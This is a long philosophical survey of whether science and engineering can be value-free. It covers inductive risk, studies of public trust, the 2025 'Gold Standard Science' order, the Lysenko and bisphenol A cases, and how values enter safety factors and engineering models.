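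Later in life Du Bois partly regretted his rule. He compared himself to an engineer who had to build a bridge across a stream before anyone could test the materials, because the situation of Black Americans called for immediate action. Bright takes him to mean that people may accept a hypothesis on less evidence than usual when waiting would do great harm. If so, Du Bois came close to the argument from inductive risk.

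According to Brown, Wilholt's reply to the younger Du Bois is that love of truth alone does not tell a scientist how to balance James's two rules. Du Bois's rule is therefore incomplete, but people might still trust scientists more if scientists followed it as far as they could. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, and Bright admits that Du Bois did not adequately justify his assumption about the public.

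### Evidence about trust

Critics of the value-free ideal also appeal to democracy. Douglas considers openness about values crucial if democracies are to use science responsibly (Douglas and Branch). Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, describes a similar proposal that followed a public quarrel among scientists over European policy on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Under the proposal, researchers would declare their interests and values, partly to promote public trust.

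In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how people react when scientists declare their values. They ran two online experiments with about 500 Americans in each. Participants read about a fictional scientist who had concluded that bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, either was or was not harmful. The scientist declared a commitment to public health, a commitment to economic growth, or no values. In the first experiment the scientist only assessed the evidence, and in the second the scientist also recommended a policy. The results gave preliminary evidence that declaring values lowers a scientist's credibility. The effect varied with whether participants shared the values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist recommended a policy.

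Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the first experiment in 2022 with nearly a thousand participants and an established questionnaire about trust. Participants tended to trust the scientist who put public health first more than the one who put economic growth first, whatever their own priorities. The study therefore did not confirm that people trust a scientist more for sharing their values. Brown cites it against the common claim that the public will trust only value-free science. It is good evidence that people do not generally trust scientists less for having values, but it concerns one chemical and one imaginary scientist. Participants may also have suspected that a scientist who spoke of economic growth was working for industry.

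Open support for a politician is riskier. *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned some of more than 4,000 Americans to read about the endorsement. Among Trump supporters, it caused a large drop in stated trust in *Nature* and a smaller drop in trust in scientists in general. They also requested substantially fewer of the journal's articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, so the loss of trust brought no clear political influence that might have justified it.

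This result supports part of what Du Bois feared, but it is not evidence for the value-free ideal, because *Nature* could endorse a candidate and still publish only papers that complied with the ideal, or stay out of elections while its authors let their politics decide how they classified their data. The experiment is better evidence for something like Weber's rule against preaching from the lectern.

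Opposed values fall somewhere between these cases. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) describes research in several European democracies, where people valued experts' independence but disapproved of experts' role in policy when it conflicted with their own interests and values. The German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* show a related tension. The share of people who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 56 percent in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, to 81 percent in April 2020, when it was about the pandemic. But more people also came to think that scientists should not get involved in politics.

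The largest recent survey, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, found little sign of a general collapse of trust. Among 71,922 people in 68 countries, average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was not low overall in any country. Seventy-eight percent of respondents thought that scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 percent considered most of them honest and 56 percent thought that they cared about people's well-being. Fifty-two percent wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public generally wants scientists to seek only truth.

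A survey like this cannot show what would happen if scientists changed how they reason. Neither can the experiments, because a participant who learns that a toxicologist cares about public health does not learn whether this affected her standard of evidence. To test Du Bois's assumption properly, researchers would need to tell some participants that a scientist had lowered her standard because missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm, and others that she had followed a fixed convention. Even a clear result would leave open the moral question of whether scientists deserve the trust they receive, since those who used their values secretly might keep the public's trust for years.

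### Gold standard science

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It cites the public's declining confidence in scientists and the failure of many studies to replicate. It requires federal agencies to conduct and use science that has nine features, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law permits. Until they write new scientific integrity policies, they must return to those in force at the end of Trump's first term.

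The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. Agencies relied on a climate scenario with implausibly high coal use, and a court rejected a worst-case approach that officials used to justify restrictions on lobster fishing. Defenders of the order could cite these as cases where officials' values affected supposedly scientific advice. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, presented the policy as a way to rebuild trust.

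Thousands of researchers signed an open letter against the order. Critics objected mainly to who would enforce reproducibility and transparency, and few objected to the standards themselves. The order requires each agency head to choose a senior political appointee to investigate alleged violations, and the appointee can correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. Critics feared that appointees would use ordinary uncertainty as an excuse to discard inconvenient findings. Strict demands for open data could also exclude long-term health studies that rely on confidential medical records, as with the earlier EPA rule.

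The White House issued guidance to agencies in June 2025, and they published plans for carrying it out that August. In another order that month, Trump told agencies to favor institutions with a record of "gold standard science" when awarding research grants, and gave political appointees a larger role in reviewing the awards.

Under the May order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. This clause bears directly on inductive risk because whether an assumption is too precautionary depends on how bad it would be to miss a danger, even if its likelihood is a factual question. A toxicologist who drops the linear model of dioxin's effects as too precautionary has made a value judgment, even though the order describes the result as unbiased science.

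A defender could accept this and say that an elected president is entitled to make that judgment. Lusk's reply to the legitimacy argument partly supports this, since he allows democratic institutions to supply values for scientists to use. But he has public deliberation in mind, and Congress has sometimes told agencies to leave a margin of safety. The timing of the intervention also matters. If a government announces in advance how it weighs false alarms against misses, toxicologists are free to report whatever they find. But an appointee who can correct their report after reading it can change the standard whenever the answer is unwelcome, and citizens would then have no independent way to judge the government's policy.

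## Telling legitimate from illegitimate value influence

A political appointee who changes a report because he dislikes its conclusion lets his values affect science, and so does a toxicologist who requires less evidence that a solvent is harmful because workers are breathing it. A defender of the value-free ideal can object to both. Most critics of the ideal want to object only to the appointee, so they have to explain the difference. Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, admit that objecting to only some influences can look hypocritical. They ask how anyone can let an academic's concern for public health affect her reading of toxicology data but forbid a company's scientist to design a study that promotes profits. Sikorski thinks critics of the ideal must accept funders' bias too.

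In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) argued that philosophers should now work on separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values in science, instead of continuing to debate the value-free ideal. They named this problem after an older one, Karl Popper's search for a test that separates science from pseudoscience.

### Lysenko and the Soviet geneticists

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became famous around 1930 for soaking and chilling wheat seed before planting, which he said would raise yields. He later claimed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings, and he rejected the concept of the gene. He relied heavily on reports from collective farms instead of controlled trials. His supporters called genetics bourgeois, and Stalin backed him. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist,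 in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Institutes then dismissed geneticists, and the field did not recover until the mid-1960s.

De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, notes that people often treat Lysenko as the standard example of political values damaging science. One can reply that the state did the damage by jailing or dismissing the people who would have corrected him. If Soviet biologists had been free to answer, a theory that failed in the fields would probably have lost support much sooner. But repression explains only why the error lasted, not why the state chose it. Stalin's police also arrested many astronomers in the 1930s, yet the government did not replace accepted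 astronomy with a political doctrine. In biology, the state suppressed the accepted theory as well as the scientists, because Lysenko promised quick harvests and officials judged genetics by its politics.

The two causes are also hard to separate in individual scientists. Elliott and Richards describe new work by Karoliina Pulkkinen, who questions the assumption that values simply flow from the top down in undemocratic states. She also considers "wishful speaking", which scientists may use to cope with an official ideology. Political values may not have affected the beliefs of a biologist who praised Lysenko to keep his laboratory.

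The Lysenko case is good evidence against treating a theory's political appeal as a reason to accept it, but nearly all critics of the value-free ideal already oppose that. It is less useful for deciding which value influences are legitimate, because almost any criterion would rule out what Lysenko and his backers did.

### Bisphenol A and the choice of rats

Research on bisphenol A is a harder test because no one was imprisoned and the disputed choices look technical. Bisphenol A is a plastics chemical that acts like a weak estrogen in the body. *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias* (Reutlinger 2020) relies on a 2005 survey by Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes, who counted how many animal studies had found statistically significant effects of low doses. They then repeated the count without the studies that used CD-SD rats, a strain that responds very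 little to estrogens.

| Studies reporting significant effects | Publicly funded | Industry-funded |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 94 of 104 (90%) | 0 of 11 |
| Without the CD-SD rat | 94 of 98 (96%) | 0 of 8 |

The use of insensitive rats was a flaw, but it does not explain most of the gap between the industry-funded and publicly funded studies. Only three of the 11 industry-funded studies that found nothing used these rats. Six publicly funded studies used the same strain and also found nothing. Publicly funded researchers later switched to more sensitive animals.

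Vom Saal and Hughes also described a problem with the controls in industry-funded studies. In two studies from 1999, researchers gave some animals DES, a powerful synthetic estrogen known to cause cancer. Like the chemical being tested, DES had no visible effect, which suggests that these experiments could not have detected a weaker estrogen. According to vom Saal and Hughes, the published articles did not say that DES had served as a positive control, and later industry-funded studies left out the positive control.

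These counts need some caution because a significant effect is not always harmful, and vom Saal was a party to the dispute, having reported effects at low doses himself. Journals' preference for positive findings may also have raised the publicly funded share. Government and academic scientists later tried to settle the dispute by sharing samples and data from the same groups of rats. Williams, in *A Landmark Study On BPA Leaves Scientists at Odds*, reports that the project instead highlighted their divisions.

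### Five kinds of proposal and three conditions

Holman and Wilholt sort the proposals for drawing the line by where each finds the source of legitimacy.

| Kind of proposal | Values may influence science if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | they are the right values | Kitcher's values that well-informed deliberators would adopt |
| Functionalist | they play the right role in reasoning | Douglas's direct and indirect roles |
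| Consequentialist | they help science achieve the right aims | Intemann's democratically endorsed aims |
| Coordinative | scientists handle them as their colleagues and the public expect | Wilholt's conventions |
| Systemic | the community is set up to criticize them | Longino's four conditions |

Holman and Wilholt judge these proposals by asking what the value-free ideal was for, following G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence before learning why it was built. In a talk also called *The New Demarcation Problem*, Holman names three purposes. Scientists should pursue truth (veracity), produce results that anyone can use for purposes the researchers did not foresee (universality), and build a trustworthy body of knowledge that society broadly accepts as legitimate (authority). Hicks quotes Holman and Wilholt as saying that anyone who wants to drop one of these purposes has to explain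 why.

Holman concludes that no current proposal achieves all three purposes. He does not claim that value-free science achieves them either, so his conclusion is not an argument for returning to that ideal. The purposes can also conflict. Toxicologists who adopt their own government's view of acceptable risk may gain authority at home, but their verdicts will be less useful in a country with different priorities.

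### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas judges a value's influence by its role in a scientist's reasoning. A value plays a direct role if it is itself a reason for a choice, and an indirect role if it only helps to decide how much evidence is enough. She allows direct roles when scientists choose a project or rule out an unethical experiment, but only indirect roles when they assess a hypothesis. A Soviet biologist who rejected genetics because he considered it bourgeois gave his politics a direct role, so he broke this rule even if he acted freely.

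To apply the rule to bisphenol A, we need to know why the researchers chose their animals. A researcher who picked CD-SD rats to make the chemical look safe let his wish for a certain answer take the place of evidence. Another might defend the same choice by saying that sensitive strains react to doses that would not hurt people, and that a false alarm would eliminate thousands of jobs. He would then be weighing the consequences of error, as Douglas wants toxicologists to do.

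Resnik and Elliott mainly object that companies have biased research by the way they designed experiments and by suppressing results, even where nobody used profit as evidence. Douglas could answer that scientists who rig a method to protect a conclusion have made their wishes a reason for the conclusion. This is a fair reading of her rule, but outsiders rarely know scientists' reasons, and the scientists may not know them either. The rule is more useful to scientists examining their own conduct than to a regulator deciding whether to rely on a study. Resnik and Elliott note that Douglas herself suggested in 2021 that managing values may require more than this one distinction.

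### One chief aim or several

Daniel Steel and Kyle Whyte avoid the question of motives by ranking values. As Resnik and Elliott describe Steel's view, non-epistemic values may break ties but may never override epistemic values in the design or interpretation of research that is feasible and ethical. By this standard, once researchers knew that more sensitive animals were available and that other teams were using them, choosing the insensitive strain was wrong even if they meant well.

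This is a better answer to the rat case, but it leaves two gaps. One is that a company may decide not to measure a chemical's hormonal effects at all. Resnik and Elliott point out that this decision can be a problem even if it doesn't clearly sacrifice any epistemic value, because the study may still answer its own narrow question well.

The other gap in Steel's rule concerns cases where the evidence is tied. Cabrera's *A Rawlsian Solution to the New Demarcation Problem* discusses Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Some patients had died during a trial, and the evidence about the causes was ambiguous. The scientists recorded the causes as unknown, which helped the drug look safe. If the evidence really was tied, Steel's rule allowed them to make that choice for commercial reasons.

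Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan think that epistemic aims should not always come first, because scientists can legitimately have other aims too. A regulator with thousands of untested chemicals may prefer a quick, rough test to a slow, accurate one because it lets her protect more people. Kitcher (2024), in *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent*, gives a similar example of researchers racing to stop an epidemic, who skip possibilities they would normally explore. Intemann adds that the public should have democratically endorsed the aims. On her view, a safety test that uses rats insensitive to the chemical being tested is wrong because it does not serve the public's aim of finding hazards.

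Steel objects that scientists might violate important epistemic standards in pursuit of their other aims. The Soviet case shows how serious this is. Producing more food was an excellent aim, and Lysenko promised to achieve it faster than the geneticists could. He was wrong, but people could find this out only by testing his methods without regard to how much they wanted them to work. Scientists may trade accuracy for speed, but only if they honestly estimate how much accuracy they are giving up. This condition makes the two views closer than they first appear.

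Kitcher goes further and asks how an ethically good scientist would rank their priorities. He praises James Hansen, who warned the US Congress about climate change in 1988 and later campaigned against fossil fuels. Kitcher says the evidence supported Hansen, but that Hansen would have been right to warn people even before it was conclusive. Many people could accept this if Hansen also said how strong the evidence was. But even Kitcher calls it dishonest to pretend that the evidence was stronger than it was, and says that only extreme circumstances could excuse doing so.

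### Values that citizens could accept

Andrew Schroeder thinks scientists who must rely on values should use those of the public or its representatives instead of their own. He would first filter out politically illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and "launder" those that rest on false beliefs. The proposal answers the complaint that experts impose their values on people who never elected them. But Cabrera notes that nobody could hold a vote on the thousands of choices in a climate model, and that a majority may be prejudiced or badly informed.

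Cabrera would instead rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own race, religion, wealth or talents. Rawls argued that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would guarantee equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and allow only inequalities that benefited the worst-off. Cabrera uses these principles to exclude racist and sexist values from science. Where the principles give no answer, he asks scientists to imagine the affected groups behind the veil. In the Vioxx case, someone who might turn out to be a patient or a shareholder would not let profits decide how to record the deaths. The same reasoning counts against testing bisphenol A on insensitive rats, since the person choosing might turn out to be a child who drinks from a plastic bottle.

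Some critics object that Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, which may not include a company's laboratory. Cabrera replies that companies affect people's lives deeply enough to count, and that the principles would limit what companies may do even if they didn't. Another difficulty is the rule that people would follow behind the veil, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would take a gamble between losing 10 and gaining 5 over one between losing 1,000 and gaining 1,000. Cabrera says this is reasonable only if, among other conditions, they cannot rely on any probabilities. Toxicologists often have at least rough probabilities, and ignoring them would mean treating a remote danger like a likely one.

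Democratic and Rawlsian proposals also do not explain what was wrong with using rats insensitive to estrogen. Public approval can determine how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, but it cannot make an uninformative experiment informative. Even voters who cared far more about jobs than about health would need tests on animals that respond to estrogen to find out what risk they were accepting.

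### Breaking the community's conventions

Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, tries to explain why biased research is an epistemic failure and not just the result of different values. He accepts that nobody can separate science from all outside influences. In his view, preference bias occurs when the preferences of researchers or their sponsors lead the researchers to break their community's methodological conventions. Toxicologists expect one another to use suitable animals, so readers of a negative result assume that the animals could have shown a positive one. Researchers who used CD-SD rats without saying that the strain was insensitive exploited that trust.

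Reutlinger objects that a convention may itself be bad. Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by the tobacco industry, testified that smoking does not cause lung cancer "in the scientific sense", because a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Smoking is neither, since some smokers never get lung cancer and some people with lung cancer never smoked. If medical researchers had adopted this definition as a convention, Wilholt could not have called Sommers biased for using it.

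The Lysenko case strengthens the objection to Wilholt's view that value influence is illegitimate when it breaches a research community's conventions. After 1948 Lysenko's doctrines were the official standard in Soviet biology, so the remaining geneticists were the ones breaking the rules. Wilholt could answer that rules imposed by a government are not the community's own conventions. But he would then need an account of how a community should arrive at its conventions, such as Longino's, because a breach alone would not show that an influence is illegitimate.

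Reutlinger's alternative is that research biased by a sponsor is epistemically wrong if and only if the researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. Suppose toxicologists start out thinking that a chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless. A good experiment shows an effect 80 percent of the time if the chemical is harmful and 5 percent of the time if it is not. After a negative result, the probability that it is harmless is

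0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

If the rats are so insensitive that they show an effect 5 percent of the time either way, the figure is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5,

which is where the toxicologists started. A company that presents this second result as evidence of safety has made a false claim, whatever its motives were and whatever other toxicologists usually do.

Defenders and critics of the value-free ideal can both accept this account, as Reutlinger intends. It explains what was wrong with the choice of rats better than the other proposals do, and it gives a reason for having the convention. But it applies only to claims researchers make about their data, so it does not settle which effects a company should look for or how much support a toxicologist needs before issuing a warning.

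### Whether there is one line to find

Resnik and Elliott doubt that any single test will work, and they think the history of the demarcation problem, the problem of telling science from non-science, supports them. Popper said that a theory is scientific if an observation could refute it. But physicists would not give up the conservation of energy because of one strange experiment, and astrology makes claims that anyone can test, such as that Mars causes violence. Many philosophers settled for lists of features that sciences tend to share. Resnik and Elliott likewise offer 18 norms, including honesty, rigor, transparency and consultation with the people affected, and would judge a study by how well it meets them overall. Inkeri Koskinen and Kristina Rolin prefer an open-ended list, to which people can add criteria as new kinds of research raise new problems.

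Lists like these fit what regulators and journal editors already do. A reviewer wouldn't need a theory of values to fault the bisphenol A studies for lacking rigor and transparency. Their weakness is that the norms can conflict, and Resnik and Elliott say that settling these conflicts takes judgment in context. Two reviewers with different politics could use the same list and still disagree about whether a study was good enough.

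Another possibility is that philosophers have combined several problems into one. In *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner draws on 50 years of environmental and health policy to distinguish two problems. The first is that mainstream advice may contain values that its audience does not share and cannot see, so someone needs to alert the public or its representatives. The second is that researchers may work toward a result that they or their sponsors want, which makes the research unreliable.

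De Melo-Martín similarly separates value imposition from epistemic distortion, and thinks both are good reasons for treating some value influences as illegitimate. She rejects two other reasons that philosophers often give. One is that values may undermine public trust, but she thinks distrust is warranted only where scientists have distorted results or imposed their values, so this reason adds nothing to the first two. The other is that some values are objectionable in themselves. She argues that sexist and racist values are already ruled out on one of the first two grounds, and that most other cases are ordinary conflicts between values that reasonable people hold.

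This division explains why some proposals handle the bisphenol A case better than others. Schroeder's proposal addresses imposition, but the use of insensitive rats is a case of distortion. Reutlinger's account addresses distortion but not imposition.

### Agreement and disagreement about cases

Almost everyone condemns inventing data, hiding a control group that failed, and jailing people who disagree. Nearly everyone also objects, for different reasons, to using rats that are insensitive to the substance being tested without disclosing it. People disagree about cases where researchers report honestly but their values still affect the conclusion.

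Cabrera imagines a scientist who sets his standard of evidence by considering which racial group each kind of error would harm, and who protects his own group. If he states the standard openly and reports the data accurately, he has made no false claim, and his prejudice plays only an indirect role. Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles is therefore not enough to exclude it. Cabrera thinks the example is as clear a case of illegitimate influence as there could be, and concludes that it matters which values scientists use. De Melo-Martín could agree that the influence is illegitimate, because fair procedures for choosing values would exclude the scientist's values.

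Holman and Wilholt's own test case is harder. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to stop water deliveries from Upper Klamath Lake, in Oregon, to protect two endangered species of fish. Farmers depended on the water, and the fish were important to the Klamath Tribes. A National Research Council review found no sound scientific basis for the lake levels the service had recommended. The service was following the Endangered Species Act, which bars agencies from putting such species at risk, but the council did not give the fish the same priority.

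De Melo-Martín argues that if both reports were scientifically sound and took account of the people affected, neither used values illegitimately, and the remaining conflict is between protecting the fish and supplying water to the farms. Someone who wants scientists to use democratically chosen values could say that Congress had already settled that conflict in favor of the fish. But a law against putting a species at risk does not specify how strong the evidence of a risk must be before farmers lose their water.

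## Whether the ideal applies to engineering and design

The biologists at Upper Klamath Lake had to judge whether two species of fish were in danger and recommend how high to keep the water. The recommendation was about how to achieve something. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996) says the main difference between natural science and engineering is that natural scientists study how things are, while designers study "how they ought to be in order to attain goals, and to function". If engineers have to mention a goal to state their results, the value-free ideal might seem irrelevant to their work.

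### Purposes and technical norms

Simon describes an artifact by its purpose, its internal structure and the environment in which people use it. A clock that runs well on a mantelpiece may fail on a rolling ship. Natural science can explain the gears and the motion of the ship, but nobody can judge whether the clock works well without knowing what it is for. Karakas and Tuboly, in *Materializing values*, similarly argue that describing a scientific instrument is not enough to establish that it performs acceptably.

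Simon held that "ought" cannot be reduced to "is", so he did not think engineers could derive their goals from facts. He also held that people can study a system that pursues a goal without sharing that goal; for example, a pacifist can calculate whether a shell will go through a steel plate.

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto has developed this idea into a defense of value freedom in engineering. He says that design sciences produce what G. H. von Wright called technical norms, which have the form "if you want A and are in situation B, do X". Von Wright's example was that if you want to make a hut habitable, you must heat it. According to *Practical Inference* (Zwart, Franssen and Kroes 2018), Niiniluoto counts this norm as true if and only if heating the hut is necessary to make it habitable. People can check whether it is necessary regardless of whether they want the hut to be habitable.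 In *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, Niiniluoto (2024) therefore calls design science value-intensive but value-neutral. His account extends Weber's analysis of means and ends to whole disciplines, including nursing and agriculture.

It also covers social policy. In 1960 the governor of Mauritius asked Richard Titmuss, a British professor of social administration, how to control the island's population growth. Titmuss recommended social security, so that people would need large families less. A priest who opposed any attempt to limit births could still have judged whether the plan would work.

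Von Wright was not sure that technical norms could be true or false. Zwart and colleagues try to remove the doubt by treating wanting something as obliging oneself to bring it about. If a person wants to make the hut habitable, and every way of doing so includes heating it, she has obliged herself to heat it. They admit that wanting something is usually weaker than such an obligation, and that real engineering norms hold only "normally", because hardly any design problem has a step that all its solutions share.

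The second admission matters more for value freedom. Simon gives the example of a device that must count to a thousand. A wheel with 1,080 notches or a set of ten on-off switches, which has 1,024 possible settings, would work. An engineer who knows only that her client wants to count to a thousand has no reason to prefer either. She needs further goals, such as a low price or easy repairs, and these may conflict. She can add them all to the "if" clause and keep the norm factual, but someone has to decide which goals to include and how much each counts.

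### Goals that are too vague to build

A stated goal can leave much of a design open, as fall detectors for elderly people show. The wearer carries a small device that alerts a caregiver if it registers four events in order: a moment of weightlessness, an impact, a period without movement, and a change from standing to lying. Engineers have to set a threshold for each event, and the goal of detecting falls does not determine what those thresholds should be. If they are too low, the device raises an alarm when someone drops into an armchair, and if they are too high, it misses real falls.

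Suppose a fall detector catches 98 of every 100 falls on a sensitive setting but gives two false alarms a week, while on a less sensitive setting it catches 85 and gives a false alarm every two months. If everyone kept using the device, the sensitive setting would be better for anyone who cares mainly about catching falls. But if the false alarms annoy three in ten users so much that they leave it in a drawer, it will catch only about 69 of every 100 falls. Engineers therefore need to know how much false alarms irritate users to predict how well the detector will work, even if they don't care about irritation for its own sake.

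A value judgment remains even if everyone keeps wearing the detector. The sensitive setting would then catch 13 more falls in every 100 but cause about 98 more false alarms a year. Engineers can measure both numbers without deciding whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms. They could let each user choose the setting, but they would still have to pick a default, and many users would never change it.

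### Side effects

An artifact also has effects that nobody wanted, and engineers have to decide which of these to look for. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) asks what a bridge should be safe against. Designers traditionally take responsibility for preventing its collapse, but people also climb on the arches, dive from the deck, throw things at boats and commit suicide by jumping. A designer can often prevent such harm more easily than anyone can later, though she can't foresee every misuse. Hansson also mentions that some drivers go faster when their cars have better brakes, which an engineer would miss by measuring only stopping distances.

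Niiniluoto proposes a checklist for assessing technology, which he writes as 6E + S. The six Es are effectiveness, economy, esthetics, ergonomy (the health of users and workers), ecology and ethics. The S stands for social effects. These cannot be added together, since they have no common unit. The checklist makes omissions easier to notice, but each heading covers far more effects than anyone could measure.

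The value-free ideal allows engineers to use values in choosing which side effects to test, because they are choosing a question, as toxicologists do when they decide which organs to examine. But people usually want engineers to say whether a design is good. Calling it good implies that the engineers haven't left out anything important, and they can't honestly say that without judging what is important.

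### Models simplified for a use

Engineers managing rivers and land often use digital maps that divide the landscape into a grid of cells, each with a height. Most mapping programs treat a cell lower than all its neighbors as an error and fill it in, because most such pits result from rounding or from a measurement taken in a small hollow. The programs are also built on the assumption that streams branch in the same pattern at every scale, so that a few measurements are enough to draw them. In 2006 Jenkins and McCauley pointed out that these assumptions make many wetlands disappear from the maps. Wetlands store floodwater, replenish groundwater and shelter rare plants and animals, so a planner who relies on the map may destroy one without knowing it was there.

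Some philosophers of engineering use cases like this to argue that non-epistemic values should help determine which models engineers adopt, and not just break ties. Engineers often build models for practical purposes, such as protecting a landscape or keeping elderly people well. Every model leaves something out, and whether an omission matters depends on the model's purpose. Engineers therefore need the values behind that purpose to judge whether the model is good enough. On this view, a less accurate model may be the better one. The argument resembles the view that scientists may have aims besides epistemic ones.

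The argument is sound as an account of how to choose a model, but the wetlands are a poor example of accuracy giving way to other values, because a map that omits wetlands is inaccurate about them. The planner has to choose between accuracy about streams and accuracy about wetlands, and she can decide which she needs more based on her concern for the environment. To find out whether a particular pit is a wetland, she would still have to send someone to look.

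The 1990 US census, which supporters of the argument also cite, arguably counts against them. Censuses tend to miss members of ethnic minorities, and the government uses the results to allocate seats in Congress and federal money. Statisticians outside the Census Bureau developed a way to correct the regional figures, and it eventually gained wide acceptance in their profession. Officials decided not to use it. The statistician Stephen Fienberg argued that their reasons were political and economic, and that equality called for the correction. If he was right, political values made the regional counts less accurate, and officials who cared only about the accuracy of those counts would have reached the fairer result.

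A defender of the ideal might propose that engineers settle all the definitions and purposes first and keep values out of the model itself. The usual reply is that definitions and simplifying assumptions are part of a model, because without them it would represent nothing. Whether they count as part of the model matters much less than whether a value that influenced the model also influences the factual claims engineers make with it. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, argue that it can, because earlier modelers' priorities may affect later conclusions, as in climate research.

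Engineers can sometimes check for such an influence by testing. If the map with no wetlands leads to bad flood forecasts, they can find this out from river gauges after a few wet winters. Forecasts of the strongest earthquake shaking at a site are harder to test, because checking them would take centuries. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering*, hold that both kinds of value affect how engineers assess models of seismic hazard. This is plausible, and it makes deferral as difficult here as in climate science.

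### One load test and two verdicts

Engineers make structures stronger than their expected use requires, and the safety factor measures how much stronger. A bridge with a factor of 2 should, by calculation, hold twice the greatest load it will carry. Suppose a footbridge hangs from steel rods. The designers expect each rod to carry at most 20 tons, and in tests each rod holds 50 tons, which is 2.5 times as much.

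| Required safety factor | Strength each rod needs | Verdict on a rod that holds 50 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 tons | Safe |
| 2 | 40 tons | Safe |
| 3 | 60 tons | Not safe |

Two engineers can agree about every test and still disagree about whether the bridge is safe. To satisfy the stricter one, the builders would need rods with about 20 percent more steel. Suppose this costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a collapse during the bridge's life from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and that a collapse would kill 50 people. The thicker rods would then save

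50 × (0.0001 − 0.000001) = 0.00495

lives on average, at about $40 million per life. A town could probably save more people by spending the money on its roads. But if the thinner rods really have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the cost falls to about $4 million per life, and the thicker rods may be a bargain.

Hansson thinks engineers use safety factors largely because they cannot rule out mistakes of this kind. The factors are meant to cover heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials, though data on extreme cases are scarce. It is hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Hansson imagines a ship so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and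 says a good engineer would install them anyway. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilities, to set priorities, and safety factors, to guard against dangers that they cannot express as probabilities.

Hansson is right about the lifeboats, but his reasoning does not determine how large a safety factor should be. A factor of 20 would guard against more mistakes than a factor of 3, but hardly anyone could afford to build bridges with it. Engineers who calculate with probabilities still have to decide how reliable a structure should be, as Ditlevsen points out in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*. He says that matching existing practice seems to be the only "politically reasonable" solution at present. Engineers who do this adopt their predecessors' judgments about lives and money.

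Clausen and Cantwell (2007) add in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that a single factor combines such judgments with technical knowledge. Part of it may reflect measurement error, and part may depend on how much people will be in or around the structure, so a theater may need a stronger roof than a barn. Toxicologists do something similar. They take a dose that did not harm rats and commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, then by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams, the limit for people is 0.5. Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of the margin comes from ignorance and how much from concern for the people at risk.

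The bridge engineers can avoid this by reporting the ratio of 2.5 and leaving the verdict to whoever sets the required factor. This works better here than in most of toxicology, because building codes usually state the factor in advance. But the ratio still depends on a convention. Engineers often measure strength by the value that 95 percent of rods exceed, and load by the value that only 5 percent of loads exceed. If they used 99 and 1 percent instead, the figures might be 46 and 22 tons, and the ratio would be about 2.1, so they have to report the convention too.

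### Whether artifacts have values

Philosophers also debate whether technology is neutral. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller) illustrates the neutral view with a knife, which one person may use to commit murder and another to peel an apple for a starving person. Joseph Pitt defends this view and holds that values belong to people, not to the things they make. Most philosophers of technology now disagree. *Technology and Normativity* (van de Poel and Kroes 2006) describes the opposing view that artifacts can be value-laden, because designers build values into them or because they acquire values through use. Van de Poel and Kroes later argued against Pitt that technology can embody values.

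This dispute is about artifacts, while the value-free ideal is about how people reason about them. A childproof cap on a medicine bottle arguably embodies a value, since its designers shaped it to protect children. Yet engineers who test how many children can open it should get the same number whether or not they share that value. Even if Pitt is right about knives, a manufacturer could still lie about how long its blades stay sharp. Niiniluoto can therefore consider technology value-laden and, without contradiction, treat a car's top speed as a fact as objective as the color of a bird.

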